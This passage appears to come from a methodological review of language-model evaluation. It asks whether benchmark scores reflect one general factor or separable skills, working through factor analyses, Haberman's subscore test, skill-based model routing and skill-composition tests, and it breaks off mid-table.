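Both descriptions predict a correlation of 0.80 between tasks of the same kind and 0.48 between tasks of different kinds. From the same results, one researcher could report a general factor with 80% of the common variance, and another could report separate factors for structure and calculation. The average correlation between tasks doesn't depend on this choice, so it is often safer to compare.

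### From one factor to eight

Kearns describes three early studies. In 2023, Burnell and others analysed 29 models on the HELM collection of benchmarks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the factors weren't independent. With so few models, the fit was also below the usual standard. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed a larger set of models and found a factor on which every task loaded highly, which they called "Artificial General Ability". The same year, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reduced seven benchmark scores to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis but doesn't separate the variance that tasks share from the variance specific to one task.

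*metabench* (Kipnis and others, 2025) shortens six popular benchmarks to less than 3% of their items. Arda and colleagues report that a single factor accounted for 79% of the variance in the full benchmarks, which helps explain why so few items were enough.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and others | 29 | HELM collection | Average correlation 0.56; largest of three factors has 33% of common variance |
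| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | Open LLM Leaderboard tasks | Average correlation 0.73; general factor has 65.6% of variance |
| Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto | 77 | 7 benchmark scores | First dimension has about 80% of variance |
| *metabench* | About 5,000 | 6 benchmarks | One factor has 79% of variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Eight factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | Average correlation 0.64; largest factor has 72% of common variance |

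The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different methods, and some percentages are shares of the total variance while others are shares of the common variance. Still, five of the six studies suggest substantial common variation. The study by Maimon and colleagues seems to be the exception.

The 60 models came from 24 families. The eight factors were named general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, specialist question answering, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning. The factors did not always group similar tasks together. MNLI and QNLI both test whether one text supports or answers another, but they belong to different factors, while competition mathematics and summarising stories both had their highest loadings on precision.

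The factors were fairly stable, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual models or tasks. When Maimon and colleagues left out 30% of the models at random, the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees. Leaving out any one task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees.

But the stability of the eight factors doesn't show that they are independent abilities. Maimon and colleagues used a rotation called varimax, which keeps factors uncorrelated, so they could not have found that two of their skills rise and fall together. Varimax also tends to spread a general factor over several narrower ones, as in the table of four invented tasks. The researchers could have tested for independence with a rotation that allows correlated factors.

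The factors also partly follow the answer format. Tasks answered with a category mostly load on general language understanding, entailment, and social judgement, while tasks answered with written text mostly load on long documents, instruction following, and precision. This resembles the "format" column in the invented table, but each task has only one format, so we can't tell from the data whether format or ability explains the pattern.

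Some of the names also have little support. The highest positive loading on "social and ethical judgement" is 0.38, for a task about recognising toxic comments, so the factor accounts for about 14% of the variance in that task (0.38 squared). The next highest is 0.33, for MMLU, and most MMLU subjects have nothing to do with ethics.

The choice of method also matters. When Maimon and colleagues repeated the analysis with principal components, the new model rankings correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73 with those from the matching factors.

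### Is the general factor just model size?

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a general factor could simply reflect the number of parameters. Kearns tested this on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, using models with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The share of variance in accuracy that size alone accounted for ranged from 12% on puzzles about who is lying to 52% on recognising humorous changes to names.

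Kearns then subtracted the accuracy that each model's size would predict and correlated what was left. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the common variation, but most of the correlation remains. Some of the remaining correlation could still come from scale, because models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of text.

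Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion that disappears once the analysis includes size. The main evidence is a comparison between a standard factor analysis and a new model with two changes. One change adds size as an influence on every factor. The other converts each accuracy B to a scale based on

log((B − c) / (1 − B)),

where c is the accuracy from guessing. Accuracy can't rise above 100% and seldom falls far below the guessing rate, so it flattens out at both ends, and the conversion corrects for this.

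| Analysis | Largest factor | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy, without size | 72% | 16% | not reported |
| Converted accuracy, without size | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Converted accuracy, with size | 41% | 36% | 14% |

The dominant factor disappears when Kearns converts the accuracies, before size enters the analysis. Adding size hardly changes the shares. It improves two measures that balance fit against complexity, so it is useful in the model, but these figures don't show that size removed the general factor.

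The three factors in the final model are not independent either. Model size accounts for 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in them, which would by itself produce correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between them. They differ mostly in the model size at which they rise. The first improves even in small models and covers tasks such as counting objects. The second improves at larger sizes and covers sarcasm and causal judgement. The third is high mainly in the largest models and covers tracking objects as people swap them. Kearns interprets the factors as three capabilities, but they could also be three levels of difficulty. Because all the tasks are multiple-choice, the study also can't show whether the same factors would appear in a different format.

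Maimon and colleagues found a much weaker link with size. Only instruction following correlated noticeably with size (0.72), mostly because of one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They attribute differences in scores to training data instead. For example, the leading models on general language understanding had trained on huge numbers of short classification exercises. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the scores. Their openly available models ranged only from 2 to 27 billion parameters, which makes any effect of size harder to detect.

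### Why the sample matters

The choice of models can change a general factor even if the abilities stay the same. Suppose each task score is the sum of a model's overall strength, which has variance G across the sample, and a part specific to the task, which has variance S. The correlation between any two tasks is then

G / (G + S).

With G = 3 and S = 1, the correlation is 0.75. If a researcher keeps only models of similar strength, so that G falls to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.33. A leaderboard that ranges from tiny experimental models to the best open models will therefore show a stronger general factor than a shortlist of leading models. The shortlist is the more relevant sample for someone choosing between two close competitors.

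Public leaderboards contain many variants of the same few base models. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. Kearns kept nearly all models, so the 4,395 entries in that sample amount to far fewer independent cases. Kearns also notes that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests.

Maimon and colleagues tested the effect of time by fitting their factors to 48 earlier models and using those factors to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The average error was 0.10 for the earlier models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. The researchers conclude that newer models have moved within the same structure, but an error three to four times as large could also mean that the structure is changing.

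Even if a general factor appeared in every sample, it would not show that a single mechanism produces the scores. Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose that models have 100 independent small skills and that each task uses a random 60 of them. Two tasks will share about 36 skills, so their correlation will be about 36/60, or 0.6. This is close to the average correlation in Kearns's data, even though no skill in the example is general.

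Training could also make scores on different abilities rise together. A developer with a larger budget can buy more training data for mathematics, law and conversation at once, which would raise all three scores even if the model handled each ability separately. Correlations can't show whether the abilities are separate or shared, so experiments that change one ability and leave the others alone are valuable.

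### Do model families share one structure?

If abilities depend on one another in a fixed way, the same pattern should appear in models from different developers. Arda and colleagues looked for such patterns in SkillEval's profiles. They counted a model as having mastered a skill if SkillEval predicted that it would answer more than half of the skill's items correctly. They linked skill A to skill B if models that had mastered B had usually mastered A too, but models that had mastered A had mastered B much less often. The first proportion had to exceed the second by more than 0.3, and the two skills had to be strongly associated.

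One link connects divisibility rules to the combinatorics of dice rolls. Of the 55 models that had mastered the dice problems, 52 had also mastered divisibility rules. Of the 167 models that had mastered divisibility rules, only 31% had also mastered the dice problems.

Arda and colleagues warn that a link from divisibility to dice problems doesn't show that models need the first skill before they can learn the second. By construction, every link runs from a more common skill to a rarer one. Differences in a single overall strength would also produce such links, because the few models strong enough for a hard skill would nearly all have mastered the easier ones.

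Arda and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi models. For each pair of families, they divided the number of links found in both by the number found in at least one, and got values from 0.09 to 0.31. For two families with the same number of links, these values mean that 17% to 47% of each family's links were also found in the other.

The overlap between families, around 0.3, is low, but it doesn't prove that abilities are organised differently in each family. The links depend heavily on the predicted success rate required for mastery. In the full set of models, cut-offs of 60%, 50% and 40% left between 209 and 391 direct links after simplification, and only 29 appeared at all three. Families also differ in strength. The rule can't link two skills in a family where nearly every model has mastered both, even if it links them in a weaker family.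 A useful baseline would be the overlap between two random halves of the same family. If that were also around 0.3, the differences between families could be mostly noise.

*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) instead starts with a learning order set by experts. It compares eight models with 18,066 students on 4,118 mathematics questions. A language model labelled each question with concepts from the New York State school standards, which specify what students should learn first. The researchers used these to work out which questions were prerequisites of others, then counted how often a model or student that answered a question correctly also answered all of its prerequisites correctly.

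| | Accuracy | Correct answers with all prerequisites met |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B, the best model | 92.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.0% | 28.0% |
| Students | 79.6% | 72.7% |

The researchers checked the labels on 400 questions and found them right for 317. On those 317 alone, the gap was about the same, with the best model scoring 55.7% and the students 81.6%.

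Cui and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge doesn't follow the human order. But the measure is strict, because a question has about 16 prerequisites on average and an error on any one of them counts as a failure. If errors were unrelated to the order of the concepts, a model with 92.5% accuracy would get all 16 right about 29% of the time (0.925¹⁶). The best model did better than that, so its errors were at least partly related to the order.

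The students' figure may also make them look better than they are. Each student attempted only some of the questions, so if the researchers counted only attempted prerequisites, each had fewer chances to fail. With two prerequisites per question, the students' accuracy would produce a figure of 63% even if their errors were unrelated.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether stronger models correctly answer every question that weaker ones do. They took the share of the weaker model's correct answers that the stronger model also got right, and rescaled it so that 0 means the overlap expected by chance and 1 means complete overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini, which were almost equally accurate, scored only 0.38. This implies that GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered about 91% of the questions that Claude got right, compared with 85% expected by chance. Openly available models overlapped more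 with one another. The researchers suggest that shared training data explains this, but they did not test it.

The questions known to weaker and stronger groups of students overlapped almost perfectly, but the comparison with models is uneven. The researchers counted a question as known to a group if more than half of the group's answers were right, which averages out individual slips and gaps, whereas each model was a single test taker. Individual students might overlap no more than the models do.

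The low overlap between the two models shows that similar totals can come from different sets of correct answers, but not that the differences follow the named abilities. To find out, researchers could ask each model every question several times, keep the questions that only one model reliably gets right, and check their labels. If those questions were spread evenly over the labels, the two models would have different correct answers but nearly the same ability profile.

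## Does an ability score say anything that the total does not?

Separate scores can be useful even when abilities are strongly correlated. If models' true calculation ability correlates at 0.8 with their true overall ability, the total gives a fair estimate of how well a model calculates, but a calculation test with little enough chance error gives a better one. Educational researchers have a standard way to compare the two, and for most of the exams they examined, the total estimated an ability better than the separate score did.

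### Haberman's test

In education, a score on part of a test is called a *subscore*, so accuracy on a benchmark slice is a subscore too. A subscore's true value is the average a test taker would get over many equivalent sets of questions. We can't observe that average, but we can estimate it from either the observed subscore or the observed total. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed reporting a subscore only if it estimates the true value more accurately than the total does.

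The comparison uses the *proportional reduction in mean squared error*. Someone who knew nothing about the test takers would guess the average for all of them, and the mean squared error would equal the variance of the true subscores. A measure that has a correlation of ρ with the true subscore removes a share ρ² of that error. For the observed subscore, ρ² is its reliability. The total has two disadvantages, because overall ability isn't the same as the ability in question and the total has some chance error of its own. The two reductions are therefore:

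- from the subscore: subscore reliability
- from the total: (true correlation)² × total reliability

The true correlation is the correlation that the subscore and the total would have without chance error. Suppose a calculation score has a reliability of 0.70 and the total has a reliability of 0.95.

| True correlation with the total | Reduction from the total | Reduction from the subscore | Better estimate |
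|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95² × 0.95 = 0.86 | 0.70 | Total |
| 0.80 | 0.80² × 0.95 = 0.61 | 0.70 | Subscore |

In the first row, a model's total score is a more accurate measure of how well it calculates than its calculation score is. The calculation score would need about two and a half times as many items to match the total's accuracy. The two scores are equally accurate when the true correlation is about 0.86.

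*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies the test to an exam for primary school teachers, which has 30 questions in each of four subjects. An imaginary candidate gets 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but has a nearly average total. The candidate's true mathematics score is estimated at 13.1 from the mathematics score and 18.3 from the total. Mathematics passes the test because its own score gives the better estimate, with a reduction in error of 0.85 against 0.76 for the total. The other three subjects fail, reading by only 0.01.

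A weighted combination of subscore and total estimates the candidate's true mathematics score at about 14.4. The combination was more accurate than either score alone in all four subjects. But a mathematics score that depends partly on reading questions is hard to explain to the person who receives it.

### What surveys of exams found

*When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?* (Sinharay, 2010) collected results for 25 exams in real use. In 16 of them, no subscore passed Haberman's test, although several of these exams report subscores to candidates. The other nine averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, and only some of their subscores passed. Simulations suggested that, to pass, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a true correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85. An earlier survey, *Reporting Subscores* (Sinharay and Haberman, 2008), also found that subscores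 added value in only a handful of tests.

An ability score based on many questions may still not add information to the total. One reading test for fifth-grade pupils had 55 vocabulary questions, and the vocabulary score had a reliability of 0.85. But true vocabulary scores were so closely related to true total scores that the observed total predicted true vocabulary scores slightly better, at 0.87, than the observed vocabulary score did.

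Sinharay and colleagues also show that people who act on weak subscores can be acting on differences that don't recur. They split the mathematics and science questions of the teachers' exam into three short forms of similar difficulty, each with ten questions per subject. On the first form, 384 candidates scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science, but only 68% of them did better in mathematics than in science on the second form. Of the 373 candidates who scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science on the first form, only 49% did better in science on the second. The mathematics questions were easier on average, which helps explain why the advantage in mathematics recurred more often.

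The total was also better at predicting science scores. Candidates' science scores on the first form had a correlation of 0.42 with their science scores on the second form, and 0.50 with their combined mathematics and science scores on that form.

Ability scores may add no information to the total score even when experts have identified the abilities a test contains. A committee identified seven areas of performance for iSkills, a test of computer and information skills, but factor analysis of the answers found only one factor. The test therefore reports a single score.

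A subscore might still be worth reporting if it predicted something outside the test, such as performance at work. But Haberman (2008) proved in *Subscores and Validity* that adding subscores to the total can raise the explained share of the outcome's variance by no more than the reliability of the part of the subscores that the total doesn't predict. If that part is mostly chance error, adding the subscores can't improve the prediction much.

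### Applying the test to language models

The choice of models to compare heavily affects whether a slice passes. If a slice has 100 items and average accuracy is 70%, the variance due to chance is 0.0021.

| Models compared | Typical spread of true accuracy | Reliability of the slice | Highest true correlation at which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad leaderboard | 15 points | 0.91 | 0.96 |
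| A shortlist of similar models | 3 points | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The last column assumes that the total is almost free of chance error, with reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.98. On the leaderboard, a slice of 100 items can be useful even if it is closely related to the total. On the shortlist, the same 100 items are useful only if the ability is quite distinct from overall strength. But true correlations also tend to be lower among similar models, because the general factor varies less, so it is hard to guess whether a slice will be useful without doing the calculation.

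*Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025) gives a shortcut for designers. The ratio of the two reductions is approximately

1.15 + 0.51r₁ − 0.67r₂,

where r₁ is the subscore's reliability and r₂ is its true correlation with the rest of the test. A subscore is worth reporting if the ratio is above 1. With a reliability of 0.59 and a correlation of 0.82, the ratio is 0.90, so the subscore fails.

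Both calculations use estimates as inputs. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method doesn't account for sampling error, and *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to account for it with significance tests. Sampling error matters little for an exam with thousands of candidates, but Zhang and colleagues had only 41 models. With that sample size, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval from about 0.75 to 0.92, which includes values that would give a clear pass and values that would give a clear failure in the calculation example.

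Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Arda and colleagues report Haberman's test, and other studies rely on weaker evidence. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compares models' rankings on each machine learning competency with their rankings by average score. Many of the correlations are below 1, and the paper concludes that the separate scores contain information that the average lacks. But chance error alone would produce correlations below 1. Even if a competency were identical to overall strength, two scores with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.95 would correlate at only about 0.82.

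Uneven scores are also not enough to show that ability scores add information beyond the total. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) measures how evenly a model's performance is spread over a benchmark's subdomains and finds that this varies widely between benchmarks. The measure helps show when an average depends on the mix of topics. But if every model scores 20 points below its total on physics, that unevenness doesn't help anyone choose between models.

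### Correlations that overall strength could produce

Zhang and colleagues tested the validity of their ability estimates by correlating them with accuracy on the items with the same label. In mathematics, 18 of the 35 abilities had rank correlations above 0.7 on at least two of three benchmarks, and nine had them on all three. In chemistry, 48 of the 58 abilities had correlations above 0.5, as did all 27 in physics.

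The estimates and the accuracies come from the same answers, so some agreement is inevitable. The larger problem is that the 41 models range from a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to GPT-5.1, so a strong model will be near the top on almost every slice, however the slice is labeled. If all 35 names referred to one general ability, a total with a reliability of 0.95 would correlate at about 0.92 with any slice whose reliability was 0.90. Correlations above 0.7 are therefore not evidence of separate abilities.

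Zhang and colleagues did not run two simple checks. They could have replaced the calculus estimate with the model's total to see whether the correlation with calculus accuracy fell, and they could have correlated the geometry estimate with calculus accuracy.

The same objection applies to the correlations between their estimates from different benchmarks. Two scores for the same ability can be correlated even when the total predicts both better, as with the science scores in the teachers' exam.

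### Predictions that the labels make by themselves

Zhang and colleagues also predicted which new items each model would answer correctly. They measured success by *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which earlier sections also used and on which guessing scores 0.5. Each item a model got right forms a pair with each item it got wrong. The AUC for that model is the share of these pairs in which the item it got right had the higher predicted probability of a correct answer, with ties counting as half. Suppose a method gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three items the model got right, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two it got wrong. The method orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.83.

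For each model, the method had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.89 on new items from the same mathematics benchmark, and between 0.77 and 0.86 on items from a different one. In chemistry it was 0.77. Two baselines, one using the model's total accuracy and the other item response theory with a single ability, had an AUC of exactly 0.50.

Those baselines could not have done better, because Zhang and colleagues gave every new item the same difficulty and discrimination. A method with one ability per model then predicts the same probability for every item, so every pair is a tie. Their own method also lacked item difficulties, but it had each item's labels, which can indicate difficulty.

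Suppose all models are identical and get 80% of algebra items and 40% of calculus items right. On a test with 50 of each, a model gets 60 items right and 40 wrong, which makes 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong item. The predictor ranks algebra items above calculus items.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Calculus | 40 × 30 = 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Algebra | Algebra | 40 × 10 = 400 | 200 |
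| Calculus | Calculus | 20 × 30 = 600 | 300 |
| Calculus | Algebra | 20 × 10 = 200 | 0 |

The AUC is 1,700/2,400, or 0.71, which is far above the baselines even though no model differs from any other. The labels help only by marking which items are hard. A fair baseline would keep the labels but give every model the same ability profile.

### What remains after removing other scores

Arda and colleagues report that baseline for SkillEval. On 200 new models, one shared profile gave an average AUC of 0.682, compared with 0.693 for individual profiles estimated from all the available answers. But AUC for one model depends only on how the method orders items, so it doesn't measure whether the method can tell that one model is stronger than another. The individual profiles did help with that, reducing the average error in predicted benchmark scores from 9.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

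Arda and colleagues separately compared each model's skill levels with its accuracy on the same skills in items kept out of training. The correlation across skills, calculated within each model, averaged 0.73. This could be because some skills are harder for all models. The same could explain the correlations that Moayeri and colleagues found between text and image benchmarks.

Arda and colleagues then made stricter comparisons across models, one skill at a time. They used *partial correlation*, which removes the influence of a third quantity from two others before correlating them. If a is the skill estimate, b is accuracy on new items with that label, and c is overall accuracy, the partial correlation is

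(r_ab − r_ac × r_bc) / √((1 − r_ac²)(1 − r_bc²)).

Suppose the skill estimate has a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on the new items, and overall accuracy has correlations of 0.90 with the estimate and 0.85 with accuracy on the new items. After controlling for overall accuracy, the correlation between the estimate and accuracy on the new items is only 0.15.

They averaged the results over the 41 skills with at least ten new items. For comparison, they shuffled the skill labels of the new items within each benchmark, so that each slice kept its size and its mix of benchmarks but lost its connection with the skill.

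| What they removed | Partial correlation | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not reported |

The correlation of 0.35 means that the skill estimates contain information that the overall score doesn't. But the estimates also predicted accuracy on shuffled slices, with a correlation of 0.22, so much of that information is about which benchmarks a model does well on. Removing the benchmark scores leaves a small correlation of 0.135 with the named skills, compared with about zero for shuffled labels. Chance error in the slices weakens all these correlations, so the true link with the named skills is probably somewhat stronger.

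Removing the subtask scores leaves almost nothing. This control is demanding because subtasks are narrow groups of items, such as puzzles about who is lying, so their scores already form a kind of ability profile. The result suggests that the benchmarks' existing subtasks capture nearly everything that the 100 generated skill names do, not that a total is enough. Arda and colleagues accept that their controls don't separate the skill estimates from subtask accuracy.

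A comparison of 81 base models with versions trained to follow instructions fits this interpretation. Estimated mastery rose by more than 0.01 on 38 skills and fell by more than 0.01 on 36, so these changes would partly cancel out in a total. After correction for 100 comparisons, 14 changes were significant, and 11 of them were increases, mostly in skills for following instructions. The profile shows where the models changed, but their scores on IFEval would also show this, because that instruction-following benchmark supplies most of the items for those skills.

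### Choosing a model for each question

A profile can be useful for routing questions to models even if its advantage over the total is small. To score each of their three models on a question, Moayeri and colleagues averaged the model's accuracy on the relevant slices, leaving out the question itself. They gave smaller slices more weight because those slices cover more specific skills. For each of 1,905 new items, Arda and colleagues chose the model with the highest predicted chance of success from a pool of 3,811.

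Both routers beat the best single model. But a router can also gain by choosing a model based on which benchmark a question comes from, without using skills. The published results for each benchmark let us estimate this simpler method's gain.

| Way of choosing | Moayeri and colleagues | Arda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everything | 68.1% | 61.6% |
| One model per benchmark | 69.6% | 64.1% |
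| By skill | 71.0% | 65.7% |

The first column weights each benchmark by its size. The middle row is slightly optimistic because the better model is chosen in hindsight. For SkillEval, that row uses only two models, the strongest overall in training and the one ranked first by item response theory.

Knowing only the name of the benchmark was enough to get about half of the gain in the first column and more than half in the second. The strongest model in SkillEval's comparison got 37.5% of the mathematics items right, while the other model got 53.0%. About 44 of the 78 extra right answers that SkillEval's router gained were on mathematics items. The overall score did not show the strongest model's weakness in mathematics, but a separate mathematics score would have shown it.

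SkillEval's remaining gain of 1.5 points is not much larger than its standard error, about 1.1 points for 1,905 items. The remaining gain for Moayeri and colleagues is much more secure because they had over 40,000 items. Nearly three-quarters of it came from MMLU-Pro, where skill routing scored 62.9% and the best single model scored 59.5%. Since Gemini was strong in science and weak in law, routing by MMLU-Pro's own subject headings might have produced much of the same gain, but Moayeri and colleagues didn't test this.

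SkillEval beat other methods that adapt to the question, including a router that used the ten most similar training items (62.1%) and IRTNet, which uses no skill labels (63.1% on average). Skill labels may therefore help to choose the best model, even though IRTNet was better at predicting single answers.

Cost savings are weaker evidence for the profiles. To save computation, SkillEval's router picks the cheapest model whose predicted chance of success is above a threshold. It beat the strongest model's accuracy at 37% of the cost. But much of the saving could come from recognising easy questions and sending them to small models, which doesn't require knowing how the models' abilities differ. When the budget was low, the router based on similar items, which uses no skill names, was more accurate than SkillEval's.

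### One small model among thousands

Arda and colleagues give another reason for choosing a model per question. On 723 of the 1,905 items, at least one model with no more than 13 billion parameters was right where the strongest model was wrong. They call these cases "weak-beats-strong" and say that skill routing can exploit them.

The strongest model failed about 732 items, and nearly every one of them was solved by at least one small model. Chance alone would produce this in such a large collection of models. If 1,000 small models each had a 1% chance of solving an item, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99.996%. On a multiple-choice item, far fewer models would be enough. A router can't use a lucky answer, because it has to choose a model before any model answers. Better evidence would be one small model that repeatedly beat the strongest on items with a particular label,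 and then did so again on new items with that label.

### When the benchmark is unfamiliar

A skill score should be most useful when a model faces a new kind of test that needs familiar skills. Arda and colleagues checked this by training SkillEval on three benchmarks and testing it on the other two, MuSR (long reasoning puzzles) and IFEval. The AUC over all the new items was 0.469, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The table shows how accurate the chosen models were.

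| Choice of model | MuSR | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 41.5% | 43.7% |
| Strongest overall in training | 46.7% | 73.1% |
| By SkillEval's profiles | 47.0% | 41.0% |

On MuSR, the skill profiles did as well as the overall score. On IFEval, they did far worse than the overall score and slightly worse than choosing at random.

Missing skills explain only part of the failure. Fifteen of the 100 skills had no training items, and 14 of those occur in IFEval, but they affect only 23% of its items. The other 77% have only labels that SkillEval had learned from other benchmarks. SkillEval's difficulty estimates for the new items may also have been wrong, which would explain the low AUC. But difficulty can't explain the poor choice of models on items with a single label, because the model with the highest level on that skill always gets the highest prediction, however hard the item is. The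 skill levels themselves must have been poor predictors of performance under the same label in IFEval.

The successful tests were less demanding. Zhang and colleagues tested transfer only between mathematics benchmarks. When Moayeri and colleagues routed a question from MMLU-Pro, they calculated skill accuracies partly from the other 12,031 questions in that benchmark. Arda and colleagues advise users to include items from the target benchmark, or from similar ones, in SkillEval's training data.

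## What happens when one ability is tested or changed by itself?

The correlation between two abilities' scores doesn't show whether the abilities are connected inside a model. Training can raise both scores at once even if the abilities are separate. Two abilities can also depend on a third without their scores being correlated. If every model in a sample reads English equally well, reading adds nothing to the correlation between chemistry and law scores, yet damage to a model's reading would lower both. Factor analysis and other studies of correlations across models therefore leave open how abilities are organised inside one model. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) similarly objects that studies correlating language models with brain activity can't show whether two stages of processing are separable. To find out whether abilities are separable,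 researchers have to test one alone, or change it and see what else changes.

### Why one change is not enough

Neuropsychologists have long drawn such conclusions from brain injuries. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites a 2005 finding by Varley and others that people who had lost most of their grammar through brain damage could still do arithmetic. This finding alone might just mean that arithmetic survives brain damage better than grammar does. A *double dissociation* also requires cases where damage harms arithmetic but spares grammar.

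The same logic applies to a language model. In this invented example, researchers damage a model in two ways and test it on chemistry.

| Change to the model | Structure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Damage aimed at calculation | 68% | 45% |
| Damage aimed at structure | 47% | 67% |

The third row rules out an explanation that the second row alone would leave open, that any damage lowers scores on calculation items first. If both kinds of damage had lowered both scores to about 55%, either the two names would refer to one ability or the damage would have been too crude to separate two abilities. The same design works with training instead of damage, by measuring gains instead of losses.

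### Questions that need one skill

A milder approach is to simplify the test without changing the model. If a model fails a question that requires both reading a chart and doing a calculation, a question about the chart alone can show whether reading was the problem. Moayeri and colleagues made short questions for this purpose from single solution steps. Models gave contradictory answers more often on skills with low slice accuracy (correlation −0.675). All the models did so more than half the time when identifying musical notes, judging where someone was looking and counting objects.

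The correlation probably overstates how well the two measures agree. Moayeri and colleagues chose the 20 skills with the lowest slice accuracy, 20 from the middle and the 20 with the highest, which produces a stronger correlation than choosing skills at random would. The correlation also pools skills and models, so it could arise because some skills are hard for every model, and it doesn't show that the short questions detect a weakness specific to one model.

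Consistency is also an ambiguous measure of skill. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question five times, with the same chance of being right each time.

| Chance that each answer is right | Chance of a contradiction among five |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 0% | 0% |

Consistency alone doesn't distinguish a model that is nearly always wrong from one that is nearly always right. To reduce this problem, Moayeri and colleagues included pairs of yes-or-no questions about contradictory claims. A model that answers yes to everything will contradict itself on these pairs, but a model that consistently answers as if a false claim were true will still pass.

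They suggest using slice accuracy to flag weak skills and the short questions to confirm the weaknesses. Frequent contradictions confirm a weakness, at least on those questions. But a model that has low slice accuracy and rarely contradicts itself may lack some other skill that the items need, or it may be confidently wrong about this one. Single-step questions with reference answers, like those in ChemInsight's diagnosis set, can distinguish these two cases.

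### Do single skills predict combinations?

A model might pass every single-skill test and still fail when a task needs several skills together. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) made an early test of this, *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"), and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing. For each prompt, they drew k skills and one topic at random and asked a model to show all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. There are about 79 million possible sets of five skills, so a model can't have memorised an answer for each.

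GPT-4 gave one point for each skill shown and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length. Each model had three attempts at a prompt, and the best one counted. The table compares the share of prompts with full marks to a prediction. If a model shows a share f of the requested skills, and its failures on different skills are independent, it should show all k skills with probability fᵏ.

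| Skills requested | GPT-4: skills shown | Predicted | Full marks | GPT-3.5: skills shown | Predicted | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 75% | 56% | 53% |
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 68% | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| 4 | 88% | 60% | 52% | 54% | 9% | 8% |
| 5 | 86% | 47% | 36% | 51% | 3% | 4% |

Most of the steep fall in full marks is what we would expect from multiplying the chances of showing each skill. But the share of skills shown also fell, from 75% to 51% for GPT-3.5, and multiplication doesn't explain that. Lack of space doesn't explain it either, because the sentence limit allows more room per skill as k grows. So each skill became harder to show when combined with more skills. However, Yu and colleagues started at two skills, so there is no single-skill score to compare with.

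Their results also showed that standard benchmarks could be poor predictors of how well a model combines skills. Tigerbot-70B-Chat ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard, but it earned full marks on only 6% of the two-skill prompts, compared with 28% for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. Yu and colleagues suspected that some developers had trained their models to score well on the leaderboard. Scores also depended on the grader, because LLaMA-2 gave higher marks than GPT-4, especially to other LLaMA-2 models.

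He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, supply the missing single-skill baseline. Their benchmark has 300 tasks of two to ten steps, with 558 skills in nine domains. Consecutive steps come from different domains and build on earlier answers, so a model might solve a mathematics problem and then use the result to plan a schedule. They measure the difficulty of switching from skill a to skill b by *skill entropy*,

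SkE(a, b) = (½(Aₐ + A_b) + 0.1) / (A_ab + 0.1),

where Aₐ and A_b are a reference model's accuracies on multi-step questions that need only one skill, and A_ab is its accuracy on two-step tasks that need a and then b. A value of 1 means that switching costs nothing. With single-skill accuracies of 80% and 60% and a combined accuracy of 50%, the value is 1.33.

All twelve models tested were less accurate on average when the same kinds of question appeared inside a mixed task. The table shows six of them, with accuracy averaged over five domains. The leading developers have since released stronger models.

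| Model | Single skill | Mixed task | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
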